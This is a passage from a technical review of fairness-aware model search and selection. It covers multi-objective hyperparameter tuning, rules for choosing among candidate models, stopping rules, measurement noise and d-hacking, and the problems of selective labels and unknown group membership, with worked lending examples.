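Recent systems search over more than the model and its hyperparameters. In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) used a genetic algorithm that also selects which records and features to train on. They gave performance a weight of 0.8 and the average of three fairness measures a weight of 0.2. They compared groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as age, race and sex, instead of one characteristic at a time.

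A search that rewards fairness can end up selecting useless models that predict "negative" for nearly everyone. To avoid this, Simões and Correia made the performance score half true positive rate and half Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well predictions match outcomes and isn't inflated by always predicting the common class.

They report that fairness improved by 14.5% on average and performance fell by 9.4%. These averages are hard to reproduce from the detailed results, where the mean changes come to about 10.5% and 11.5%. The differences between datasets matter more:

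- **Credit card defaults.** The selection rate gap fell from 0.49 to 0.34, but the true positive rate also fell, from 37% to 26%.
- **Bank marketing.** The gap fell from 0.41 to 0.29, and the true positive rate from 48% to 39%.
- **Adult.** The gap fell by only 4%, and performance by a similar amount.

On the Adult dataset, the measure of equalized odds stayed close to 1, its worst possible value, whether or not the search took fairness into account. Some combinations of age, race and sex contain very few people in this dataset, so a few cases were probably enough to keep the measure high. The fairness-aware search chose simpler models, such as logistic regression, more often than the ordinary search, and trained them on about a third less data.

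d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, search for a frontier instead of a single model. FairRF tunes random forests with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm based on non-dominated sorting. It also flips the recorded sex, race or age group of some people in the training data, and the search decides what share to flip. Compared with ordinary tuned classifiers, it had the smallest selection rate gap in seven of eight combinations of dataset and characteristic, usually without losing accuracy.

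FairRF did less well against specialised methods. For combinations of the selection rate gap with performance, reweighing with logistic regression appeared most often on the frontier. Reweighing changes how much each training example counts, based on the person's group and outcome. It did better than FairRF on the selection rate gap even though FairRF directly minimises that gap, which suggests that developers should include this simple method in any search.

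### Computing cost and available tools

Searches on tables of data take a modest amount of time. A full FairRF search took about 10 minutes on a machine with 32 processors, and Simões and Correia gave each search 30 minutes. Large neural networks take much longer to tune. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tuned a model that links images with text, and completed only 41 to 150 trials in 24 hours, depending on the model.

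A search can save time by training on less data. In *Fair and Green Hyperparameter Optimization*, Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2022) let a search choose between evaluating a configuration on all the data and evaluating it on half, which took half the computation. Before relying on the half-data results, the search checked how well they agreed with the full-data results. With the same amount of computation, this method found slightly better frontiers than ParEGO for neural networks on two datasets, but there was no significant difference for XGBoost.

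Developers don't need to write these methods themselves. Perrone and colleagues released their code for searching under a fairness limit through AutoGluon, an open-source library for automated machine learning. BoTorch, a library for Bayesian optimisation, includes ParEGO. An extension of FLAML, another automated system, chooses during the search whether to use its next share of computing resources to try new configurations or to reduce bias in promising ones. Simões and Correia have also published their code, but they say most automated systems still focus on predictive performance.

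Some tools leave more of the decision to the user. FairPilot, which Di Carlo and colleagues tested on student data, trains a model for every combination of hyperparameters on a grid in advance, then displays the frontier for whichever fairness measures the user selects. *FairAgent* (2025) describes a system in which language models help the user choose a bias-reduction method. The system then tunes the hyperparameters to meet the user's fairness requirement with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

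Weerts and colleagues support tools like these but warn that a search improves only the metric it is given. It can equalise false positive rates between two groups by making more mistakes about the group with the lower rate, without helping anyone in the other. They also worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Someone who receives a model labelled as fair may check it less carefully than one they had tuned by hand.

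## How many candidates should be tried, and which one should be chosen?

Every search method produces a list of trained models and their scores. The developer still has to decide whether the list is long enough and which model to choose. Several rules for choosing are in common use, and they can lead to different choices from the same list.

### Seven rules and five models

Suppose the lender has trained five models and scored them on its validation data.

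| Model | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 91.0% | 18 points | 80% |
| M2 | 90.8% | 9 points | 84% |
| M3 | 90.2% | 6 points | 87% |
| M4 | 88.5% | 2 points | 86% |
| M5 | 90.5% | 12 points | 82% |

The lender can discard M5 because M2 is better on every measure. The other four are on the Pareto frontier between accuracy and the gap, and each is the right choice under at least one rule.

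| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | M1 |
| Smallest gap within 0.5 points of the best accuracy | M2 |
| Highest accuracy with a gap of 6 points or less | M3 |
| Highest worst-group accuracy | M3 |
| Highest sum of accuracy and (100 − gap), equally weighted | M4 |
| Shortest distance to an ideal point | M3 |
| Human choice from the frontier | M1, M2, M3 or M4 |

A developer who picks the rule for choosing a model after seeing the candidates' scores can justify almost any choice. Writing the rule down before the search prevents this.

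An **accuracy tolerance** selects the model with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough, while a **disparity limit** selects the most accurate model among those with a small enough gap. Both are sensitive to the number chosen. If the lender widens the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.8 points, M3 qualifies and replaces M2. If it tightens the gap limit from 6 points to 5, only M4 qualifies, and M4 makes 17 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than M3. A tolerance has the advantage that at least one model always qualifies, whereas a strict limit may rule out all of them. Hays and colleagues also search for the smallest gap among sufficiently accurate models, and argue that this matches the search for alternatives under US discrimination law, which is limited to practices that meet a business's needs.

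With a **weighted sum**, M4 has the best score at equal weights because the gaps on this list vary far more than the accuracies. M4 remains the best choice until accuracy has about 70% of the weight. M3 is then best up to about 83%, M2 up to about 98%, and M1 only above that. So a lender that deploys M1 is acting as if one point of accuracy were worth at least 45 points of the selection rate gap, which few lenders would defend.

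The **ideal point** combines the best value of each score anywhere on the list, here 91.0% accuracy and a 2-point gap. No model achieves both, so the rule selects the nearest one. Dividing each shortfall by the range of that score on the list gives

$$D=\sqrt{\left(\frac{91.0-\text{accuracy}}{2.5}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{gap}-2}{16}\right)^2}$$

M3 has the shortest distance, 0.41, followed by M2 at 0.44. The ranges act as implicit weights, so this rule is less neutral than it looks, and they depend on which models are on the list. If the lender had never trained M4, the ideal point would be 91.0% and 6 points, the ranges would shrink to 0.8 and 12 points, and M2 would win easily. It is hard to see why leaving out a model that the rule rejects anyway should change the choice between two others.

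**Worst-group accuracy** selects M3, whereas a rule based on gaps can favor a model that is less accurate for both groups. Suppose group B makes up a fifth of the applicants and has the lower accuracy under both models. M3 is then 91.0% accurate for group A and 87% for group B, while M4 is 89.1% and 86% accurate. M4 still wins the equally weighted sum. The smaller gap might be worth having, since group B's share of loans is closer to group A's under M4, but the lender should know that it comes with worse decisions in both groups.

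For a **human choice from the frontier**, it helps to list how many mistakes each step adds and how much it narrows the gap. Per 1,000 applicants, moving from M1 to M2 adds two mistakes and narrows the gap by 9 points. Moving from M2 to M3 adds six mistakes for 3 points, and moving from M3 to M4 adds 17 mistakes for 4 points. Most people would probably take the first step. Whether to take the others depends on how much harm the mistakes do and to whom.

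Samad and colleagues recommend a human choice of this kind for mortgage lending, following a method that Lee and Floridi proposed in 2021. The lender first defines its aims as measurable quantities, such as financial inclusion and the negative impact on minority borrowers. It then trains several types of model, checks which features act as proxies for race, and plots the trade-offs before choosing. The lender has to state its priorities to use this method, but the result depends heavily on how it defines "financial inclusion", and two lenders with different values could choose different models from the same plot. Samad and colleagues accept this, and see the method as a way to structure a decision that people still have to make.

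### How the rules perform in tests

The invented example assumes that the scores are exact. In practice, a rule based on the right quantity can still lead to a poor choice because that quantity is hard to measure. Researchers have tested this mainly for worst-group accuracy.

The largest comparison in medical imaging is a few years old. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, used ten datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans, with patients grouped by age, sex, race or skin type. They tuned ordinary models with no bias-reduction method and applied three selection rules to the results:

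- **Overall performance.** Choose the model with the best score across all patients.
- **Minimax Pareto selection.** From the Pareto frontier of the groups' results, choose the model with the highest AUC for its worst-off group.
- **Distance to an ideal point.** Choose the model closest to the best AUC that any model achieved for each group.

Each selection rule received a rank from 1 (best) to 3 on each dataset. For the AUC of the worst-off group, minimax selection had an average rank of about 1.5 and selection by overall performance about 2.5, a statistically significant difference. Minimax selection was not significantly worse on overall AUC. A hospital could therefore help its worst-served patients just by choosing differently among the models it has already trained.

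However, ranks don't show how large the benefit was. A rule that wins by a thousandth of a point on every dataset gets the same rank as one that wins by five points. Overall AUC may also have fallen even though no significant loss was found, especially as three of the ten datasets contained fewer than 400 scans.

For diagnosis, Zong and colleagues prefer comparing models by worst-group performance to comparing them by the gaps between groups, because a developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the group with better results. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it helps no patient. The researchers see a stronger case for comparing gaps when a hospital allocates something scarce, such as intensive care beds, because giving a bed to one patient means another goes without. Some of the methods they tested improved results for every group but widened the gap, and the researchers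 leave open whether such a model is fairer.

Gap-based rules can also favour models that are bad for everyone. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to outline breast tumours on MRI scans and predict how patients would respond to treatment. Some weak entries looked particularly fair because they performed poorly across all groups. The paper suggests that future competitions give fairness more weight as performance rises. The changing weight in FB-auto works similarly. A developer can get much of the same protection by setting a minimum accuracy before comparing gaps.

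More recent experiments show that selecting on worst-group accuracy can backfire when there are many groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) redrew photographs in different visual styles and treated each combination of subject and style as a group, so 8 subjects and 8 styles, for example, make 64 groups. In the training data, each subject appeared mostly in one style, so a model could learn to recognise the style instead of the subject. The validation and test data were balanced.

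The researchers tuned a method that trains on equal numbers of images from every group, and compared three ways of choosing its hyperparameters on a set of texture images. They ran each combination 50 times. With 16 or more groups, choosing by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group accuracy on test data than choosing by the accuracy of the single worst group. With 64 groups, even choosing by overall accuracy did slightly better than choosing by the single worst group.

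To see why this can happen, suppose a model is truly 80% accurate on all 64 groups and the validation data contain 20 images of each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 64 measured accuracies will usually be 60% or less, so if a developer compares models by that number, the differences will mostly be due to chance. Averaging the three lowest accuracies reduces the influence of any one group. Mussard and colleagues also point out that on difficult datasets the worst group's accuracy is often close to zero whatever the hyperparameters, so it can't guide Bayesian optimisation towards better ones.

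The groups in these experiments are artistic styles, which are only loosely comparable to demographic groups. But an employer that groups people by combinations of age, sex and ethnicity can easily have 64 groups too, and some will be tiny.

The amount of data matters even with few groups. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) simulated a prediction task in which the groups were overlapping ranges of a single variable. They designed the task so that improving the fit for one of the larger groups reduced the total error but made predictions worse for part of the smallest group. They then tuned four algorithms using either the total error or the worst group's error, and repeated each test 20 times.

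With 26,000 training points, each tuning criterion did best on its own measure. With 260 points, tuning by worst-group error became unreliable. For one algorithm, which makes partly random predictions, it produced a larger worst-group error than tuning by total error did. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to tune for the measure they care about when they have plenty of validation data, and to consider total error when they don't. *M²FGB* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with real data. Tuning boosted trees on a weighted sum of overall and worst-group accuracy overfitted the validation data because the smallest group had so few people.

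These results are reasonably consistent. Worst-group accuracy is a good selection rule when there are a few large groups, as in most of the medical datasets, but a poor one when the worst group's score depends on only a few cases. The advice to use total error instead is harder to accept when the group at risk is small, because that group's errors barely affect the total. Collecting more validation data for that group, or averaging the scores of several of the worst groups, would reduce the noise while still favoring models that do better on the worst-served groups.

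None of these experiments compares all seven rules, and the right rule depends partly on the decision. *Addressing Fairness Issues in Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, describes rules such as minimax selection as ideal and theoretical, and advises healthcare practitioners to weigh precision against fairness according to what the application needs.

### Choosing with several fairness measures

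So far the lender has compared models on one or two measures of fairness. If it includes only one measure in its search, it won't find out whether that measure conflicts with others.

Robertson and colleagues studied how often such conflicts occur. They tuned random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on five datasets, using an evolutionary search with five objectives. The first was performance. The next three measured group fairness, using the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The fifth measured individual fairness, which is worse when people with the same true outcome receive different decisions.

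To measure a conflict, they ran separate searches for each fairness measure and compared the frontiers. If *H*<sub>j</sub> is the share of the possible area that a frontier covers when plotted on performance and measure *j*, the conflict is

$$C(i,j)=H_j(\text{search on } j)-H_j(\text{search on } i)$$

A value near zero means that a search on measure *i* also finds good models for measure *j*, while a large positive value means that it misses them.

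The conflicts varied between datasets and, to a lesser extent, between model types. For random forests on the Adult income data, the conflict between individual fairness and the true positive rate gap was 0.337, about a third of the scale. On a dataset of law school applicants, individual fairness conflicted with all three group measures (0.18 to 0.23), but the group measures didn't conflict with each other. With random forests on the COMPAS data, searching on the selection rate gap found better models for the other measures than searching on those measures directly. That result came from a single unusually good model, so it may be luck.

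Since the conflicts are hard to predict, Robertson and colleagues suggest searching on all the measures first and then deciding how important each one is. This appears to sacrifice little quality. With the same number of training runs, the five-objective search found frontiers about as good as those from separate two-objective searches.

An imaginary negotiation over law school admissions illustrates the next step. The university wants high academic standards, and its diversity committee wants more equal admission rates. The two sides agree to weight performance and the selection rate gap at 0.5 each. They then compare two models from the frontiers, one chosen for a small selection rate gap and the other for individual fairness. The first admits 13% of Black applicants and the second 8%. For every 100 Black applicants, the first model therefore admits five more, of whom three are qualified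 according to the data and two are not.

Both sides worry that if the unqualified students struggle, people will take it as evidence against future Black applicants, a self-fulfilling prophecy. So they change the weights to 0.5 for performance, 0.2 for the selection rate gap and 0.3 for individual fairness, and choose a model between the two.

Similar weights would also change the lender's choice. It chose M4 with weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on the gap. With 0.5 on accuracy, 0.2 on the gap and 0.3 on worst-group accuracy, the lender would choose M3, which scores 90.0 to M4's 89.7.

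The law school example shows how a group might reach a decision, but not that the decision was a good one. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the new weights reduce the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they have no data on how the admitted students did or how anyone reacted. "Qualified" here means only that a student's first-year grades were high enough. Nothing in the discussion explains why the weight on individual fairness should be 0.3 rather than 0.2 or 0.4. It would be sensible to check whether nearby weights change the choice.

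Limits are an alternative to weights, but they are harder to set when there are several measures, because a model may not be able to meet them all even if each is reasonable. If the lender required a gap of 5 points or less and a worst-group accuracy of at least 87%, M4 would meet the first limit and M3 the second, but no model would meet both. Robertson and colleagues argue that developers rarely know in advance which combinations are achievable, and consider this the main reason to explore the frontier first.

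### When to stop training more models

The lender rejected M5 because M2 was on the list. If it had trained only M1 and M5, it would have deployed M5 under a 0.5-point tolerance, and the gap would have been 12 points instead of 9. Training more models gives every selection rule more options, but each new model helps less than the one before.

If the gaps follow a bell curve, the smallest of 10 gaps will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, the smallest of 60 about 2.3 and the smallest of 1,000 about 3.2. The gradient-boosted trees that Hays and colleagues trained on the income data had an average gap of 10.9 points, so the smallest gap would be about 8.9 points after 10 models, 7.9 after 60 and 6.7 after 1,000. A developer doesn't know the average or the spread in advance, and has only the models trained so far to help decide when to stop.

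Hays and colleagues treat this as a comparison of costs and benefits. The developer trains models one at a time with the same randomised procedure, and keeps the one with the smallest gap, *u*. If *Q* is the gap of the next model, the expected improvement from training it is

$$g(u)=P(Q<u)\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\,u-Q \mid Q<u\,\right]$$

The expected improvement, *g*(*u*), is the chance that the next model is better, multiplied by how much better it will be on average if it is. If one more model costs *c*, and reducing the gap by one point is worth *b*, training another model pays off if *g*(*u*) is greater than γ = *c*/*b*. For example, if a model costs $500 to train and check, and the developer would pay $1,000 to reduce the gap by a point, γ is 0.5 points.

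The developer can't calculate *g*(*u*) without knowing how the gaps are distributed, so the method replaces both factors with upper bounds. The simplest bound on the size of the improvement is *u* itself, since the gap can't fall below zero. The bound on the chance of improvement after *t* models, for *t* of 2 or more, is

$$\bar p_t = 1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails at any point in the search, usually 5%. The developer stops when

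$$u\cdot\bar p_t<\gamma$$

The bound on the chance holds for any distribution because it depends only on how the models rank. If a share θ of the models the procedure could produce were better than the current best, the probability of missing them *t* times in a row would be (1 − θ)ᵗ. A long search that hasn't found anything better is therefore evidence that θ is small.

Suppose the developer has trained 60 models, the smallest gap is 6 points, and δ is 0.05. Then

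$$\bar p_{60}=1-\left(\frac{59}{0.05}+1\right)^{-1/59}=1-1181^{-1/59}\approx 0.113$$

The next model has at most an 11.3% chance of being better, so the expected improvement is at most 6 × 0.113 = 0.68 points. This is more than 0.5, so the developer continues. If the developer finds no better model, the bound falls below 0.5 points after 87 models and the developer stops.

Both bounds are conservative. A developer who had committed in advance to training exactly 60 models could use a bound of 4.9% instead of 11.3%. The larger figure is needed because the developer can check after every model and stop at any time. The bound on the size of the improvement is even looser, because it is calculated as if any better model would have no gap at all. If the developer assumes that models become rarer as the gap gets smaller, the expected improvement is at most half of *u*, and the search in this example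 would end after 38 models.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on their pools of retrained models, where they could calculate the true expected improvement and see when an ideal search would have stopped. The rule generally stopped tens of models later than that. It did worse for logistic regression on all three datasets and for every method on the mortgage data. They also tried using the models already trained to estimate the size of the improvement, but this made the bounds slightly looser, because part of the permitted 5% risk had to cover errors in the estimate.

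After about 60 models, the true gains in narrowing the gap averaged only hundredths of a percentage point per model, and for several combinations of dataset and method they were tiny after fewer than 10. Even so, another 100 models at 0.02 points each could narrow the gap by as much as 2 points, although the real figure would be lower because the gains keep shrinking.

Whether that is worth doing depends on the cost of training. Hays and colleagues estimate that their 4 million models cost about $165 in computing, or $0.00004 each. At that price, if the best gap stayed at 6 points, a developer who valued a one-point reduction at a dollar would have to train more than 2 million models before meeting the stopping rule, at a computing cost of about $100. For small models, the staff time needed to check candidates will probably limit the search more than computing does, and it should be included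 in *c*. The accuracy requirement also raises the cost, because if only one model in four is accurate enough to deploy, each usable candidate takes four training runs.

The guarantee is less secure when developers measure gaps on limited data, as they always do in practice. It then also requires an assumption about measurement error, roughly that the best model's measured gap is at least as favorable as the next best model's would be. When Hays and colleagues used exact gaps, the bound failed fewer than 10 times in hundreds of thousands of simulated searches. When they measured gaps on small samples, it failed in 16% to 38% of searches on the employment data, well above the 5% target, and in up to 8% on the income data. It never failed for ordinary training on the mortgage data.

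The researchers attribute these failures to their simulation, which drew repeatedly from a fixed pool of models. They expect the assumption to hold in normal use, which is plausible, but they haven't shown this on a real search. A failure means only that the bound was too low at some point in the first 100 models, which wouldn't always make the developer stop too early.

The rule works for random search as well as for retraining, because a developer can include a random draw of hyperparameters in the procedure. It doesn't cover Bayesian optimisation or evolutionary search, where earlier results influence which configuration is tried next. Hays and colleagues think extending it to such methods would need new mathematics.

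Reaching the stopping point means only that training more models with the same procedure isn't worthwhile. On the mortgage data, even the best of 1,000 logistic regression models would probably have a gap of about 23 points, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees had average gaps of 19 points and were more accurate. Switching to another type of model after a few dozen logistic regressions would have helped more than training a thousand of them.

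## Does a fairer choice hold up on new data?

A fairer choice usually holds up only in part on new data, because developers compare gaps between groups measured on a limited number of people. The model with the smallest measured gap tends to be one whose gap looked smaller by chance, and that part of the improvement disappears on new data. How much remains depends mainly on how many people from the smaller group were in the validation data and how much the candidate models really differ.

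### Why the smallest gap looks better than it is

Suppose a model approves a share q of a group in the long run, and a developer measures that share on n people. The 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If q is 50% and n is 100, the margin is 9.8 points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. With 10,000 people, a hundred times as many, the margin only falls to a tenth of that, about 1 point.

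A gap is the difference between two such rates, so it is noisier than either. Its margin of error is 13.9 points for two groups of 100 and 1.4 points for two groups of 10,000. The smaller group contributes most of the error. With the lender's 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, the margin is 7.7 points, and it would still be 6.9 points if group A were infinitely large.

Gaps in true positive rates are even harder to measure, because the rates are calculated only from actual positive cases. Some conditions in Forde and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment had about 50 positive cases per sex. With that many cases and a true positive rate of 80%, the gap between men and women has a margin of error of almost 16 percentage points.

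Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these figures suggest. If a developer scores every model on the same people, an unusual sample affects all the models similarly, and only the people on whom the models disagree can change the ranking. Suppose two of the lender's models disagree about a tenth of the applicants in each group. The difference between their gaps then has a margin of error of about 5 points. The lender could therefore tell M1 from M2 in the earlier list, whose gaps were 18 and 9 points, but not M2 from M3, whose gaps were 9 and 6.

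Choosing the minimum turns this noise into a bias. Hays and colleagues therefore distinguish the chosen model's measured gap, which the developer sees, from its true gap, which future applicants experience. If true gaps and measurement errors both follow bell curves, the expected share of the apparent improvement that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_{true}^2}{\sigma_{true}^2+\sigma_{noise}^2}$$

where the two σs are the standard deviations of the true gaps and of the errors. Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the errors one of 2 points. The best of 60 models will look about 5.8 points better than average, but only 36% of that, or 2.1 points, is real. With 16 times as much validation data, the errors shrink to 0.5 points. The best model then looks only 3.7 points better than average, but 3.3 points of the improvement are real. More data makes the search look less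 successful and work better.

### Ten thousand models per setting

Laufer and colleagues measured how much of the improvement remains on new data. They divided the Adult and German Credit datasets into training, evaluation and test data. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, varying them by randomly resampling the training data. For random forests, they also tried varying only the random seed. They then imitated a developer's search by drawing up to 100 of these models, choosing the one with the smallest selection rate gap on the evaluation data, and measuring that model's gap on the test data. They repeated this 2,000 times.

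The table compares the chosen model with the average model in the same search. Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones. Utility again combines the true and false positive rates. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the test data.

| Dataset | Model and search | Change in gap | Change in utility | Also fairest on test data |
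|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree, resampling | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest, new seed | −0.6* | +1.3* | 30% |
| Adult | Random forest, resampling | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
| German Credit | Decision tree, resampling | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression, resampling | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8% |
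| German Credit | Random forest, new seed | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German Credit | Random forest, resampling | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3% |

On Adult, the gap narrowed in every setting, though by less than a percentage point when only the random seed changed. On German Credit, no reduction was significant. The evaluation data there were almost useless for identifying the fairest of 100 models, which a random pick would find 1% of the time. German Credit has only 1,000 records, split three ways, and Laufer and colleagues also point out that its gap was already tiny, which left little to improve.

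As described, each repetition of the experiment draws different models but uses the same division of the data. The significance tests, marked by asterisks, therefore account for chance in which models were drawn, but not in how the data was divided.

Even on Adult, the search with random forests usually rejected a model that turned out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish companies for considering and rejecting such a model, because a company searching in good faith will often reject one.

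Picking the fairest result after seeing how models perform on new data wouldn't always help much either. In its hospital study, *Allocation Multiplicity* simulated a care programme with too few places, using four ways of generating hundreds of models with nearly equal validation performance. It applied the models to new groups of 1,000 patients and only then picked the fairest result. Even in that result, the Black patients selected had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the White patients selected, so Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. An equally useful selection with a ratio of 0.9 existed, but finding it required knowing who would fall ill.

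### Models that only look fair

A developer can also exploit the noise by choosing a model because it scores well on fairness in one particular sample. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. A developer can d-hack deliberately, or unintentionally by testing many models and reporting the best score.

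To demonstrate it, they trained four types of model with a method that reduces the selection rate gap between men and women. They used 2,754 mortgage records from the Boston area and the German Credit data, and randomly split each dataset into training and test data ten times. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, and the gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

| Model type | Boston, average | Boston, one split | German Credit, average | German Credit, one split |
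|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

In Boston, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of any other type, yet a company that reported only the chosen split could call it the fairest of the four. The German Credit result is weaker evidence, because the four averages are within about a point of each other and each test set has only 200 people. If a model approves 70% of them, the margin of error on the gap is at least 13 points, so it is doubtful that logistic regression is really the least fair. But the example does show that a gap of 0.8 points on 200 people is poor evidence that a model is fair.

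Developers can also make a model look fairer by reporting only the measures on which it does well, a practice that *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes. The paper calls Northpointe's defence of COMPAS the most famous case. That is a little harsh, because no tool could have satisfied both Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's. If Northpointe left out unfavourable results, that would have been the problem, not the tool's failure to meet every standard.

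Critics of a model can also benefit from selection. Laufer and colleagues imagine a company that deploys one of two models that looked identical during development. In data collected afterwards, the other model appears to have a smaller gap between groups. A critic who searches with those later data will often find a "fairer" model that the company could not have recognised at the time.

### Safeguards

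The simplest protection is to measure the chosen model's gap on the test data only once. Suppose 20 models all have true gaps slightly above a legal or company limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Similar models tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance would be lower, but a pass is still weak evidence that a model meets the limit unless the developer also reports how many models they tested.

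Black and colleagues recommend checking fairness with the methods developers already use for accuracy, such as confidence intervals. If M3's gap of 6 points was measured on 800 people in one group and 200 in the other, the interval runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the lender can't claim to have met a 10-point limit. Measuring a gap to within 2 points takes about 4,800 people in each group when approval rates are near 50%, and few small groups have that many in practice.

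Another check is to repeat the whole procedure on many random splits, which would have revealed the problem with logistic regression in Boston. Repeating it makes the result depend less on any one split, but every split draws on the same records, so this can't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) combines several of these ideas in a formal test. The analyst looks for a better algorithm on one part of the data and tests the improvement on the rest, using the bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) to decide how large an improvement must be to count. The analyst repeats this with different splits and reports the median p-value, so nobody can pick the most favourable split. In the paper's application, large improvements in fairness without any loss of accuracy passed this test.

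Other safeguards limit the developer's freedom. Black and colleagues suggest that developers register their fairness tests in advance and keep a record of every analysis. They also describe a "discrimination stress test", in which a regulator measures the gap on a hypothetical population that the developer hasn't seen. Developers can overfit even a hidden dataset if their models are tested on it often enough, so the regulator would have to keep changing it. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) propose multiverse analysis, running every plausible combination of design decisions and looking at the full range of fairness scores instead of one.

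### When only approved applicants have known outcomes

All these checks assume that the test data contain the right answers, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It can make error rates meaningless, but it doesn't affect selection rates, which can be calculated without knowing who repaid.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove an extreme case in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. If a lender calculates true positive rates only from people with a repayment record, the measured gap between groups is always zero. The lender approved everyone who has a record, so the rate is 100% in every group, however many creditworthy people from one group it refused. Testing a new model on old loans is slightly better, since the new model may reject some of those borrowers, but the lender still can't see how it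 treats good payers whom the old system turned away.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, offer a way to search for a fairer model despite the missing outcomes:

1. Use the funded applications to estimate the probability of default from the information on the form.
2. Apply that estimate to the applications without outcomes. One version keeps the recorded outcomes of funded loans, and the other replaces those with estimates too.
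3. Among models whose estimated loss on all applicants is within a tolerance of an existing model's, find the one with the smallest disparity.

The researchers tried it on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with the rest. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. To have a right answer for every applicant, the researchers simulated new funding decisions and defaults based on patterns in the real ones.

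On all applicants, their method reduced the difference in average predicted risk between the two groups while predicting defaults about as well as models built without regard to fairness. It also predicted defaults better than every model trained on funded applications alone, and only one of those models had a smaller disparity. When the researchers scored the models on funded applicants only, every method's disparity looked smaller than it was across all applicants. A lender that tests only on its own borrowers would therefore tend to underestimate the disparity.

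The method assumes that applicants with the same recorded information are equally likely to default whether or not they got a loan, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of funding. The first assumption is true in the simulation by design, because the simulated decisions use only the recorded information. It may not hold for real decisions, because a loan officer might have noticed something that isn't on the form. The estimates are also based on only a few defaults (fewer than 70, or 2.0% of the funded loans).

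Errors in the estimated outcomes can distort the accuracy gap between groups even when they are equal across groups. Valdrighi and colleagues calculate the error in a group's measured accuracy as its rejection rate multiplied by the average error in its estimated outcomes. Suppose a lender overestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 points in both groups, and rejects 30% of group A and 70% of group B. It understates its accuracy by 3 points for group A and 7 for group B, so the accuracy gap is wrong by 4 points. Their method encourages the lender to approve some applicants it would normally reject, to learn whether they repay. In partly simulated tests, this achieved fairness and performance comparable to those of a system with access to every outcome. A real lender would bear the cost of the extra defaults.

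Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, avoid assumptions about who got a loan and instead consider every possible set of missing outcomes. If the current algorithm is off the frontier between fairness and accuracy under every set, their method constructs a single alternative that, whatever the missing outcomes are, is more accurate for both groups and does not widen the gap in selection rates.

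That is a strong guarantee, but it may rarely be available. With 55% of outcomes missing, as in the Australian data, a model's overall accuracy could lie within a range 55 percentage points wide. Comparing two models is easier, because only the people for whom their predictions differ affect the comparison. Liu and colleagues have not yet published applications to real data, so it isn't clear how often the method gives a definite answer.

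Missing outcomes can also affect results on the well-known COMPAS dataset. Coston and colleagues searched for models that fit the data about as well as the COMPAS scores did, and tested them on a half of the data they had held back. Under COMPAS, the average predicted risk was 19.4 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. Among the alternatives, the difference ranged from 12.0 points higher to 6.0 points lower. The improvement held on the test data, but the dataset leaves out defendants who stayed in jail, and the analysis does not correct for their absence.

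### When group membership is unknown

A company that doesn't record race may guess it from names and addresses. Suppose the guess is right for a share a of the people it places in group A and a share b of those it places in group B. If the model treats wrongly labelled people like the rest of their true group, then

$$\text{measured gap}=(a+b-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6 points. The guesses shrink every model's gap in the same proportion, so they don't change the models' ranking, but they make noise more likely to obscure it.

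This result can fail when the model and the guess about a person's group are based on the same information. If both use postcode, for example, the model may treat a wrongly labelled person more like members of their assigned group, which can make the measured gap larger than the true one. A model that relies heavily on postcode would also look less fair than one that discriminates just as much through other features, so the ranking could be wrong.

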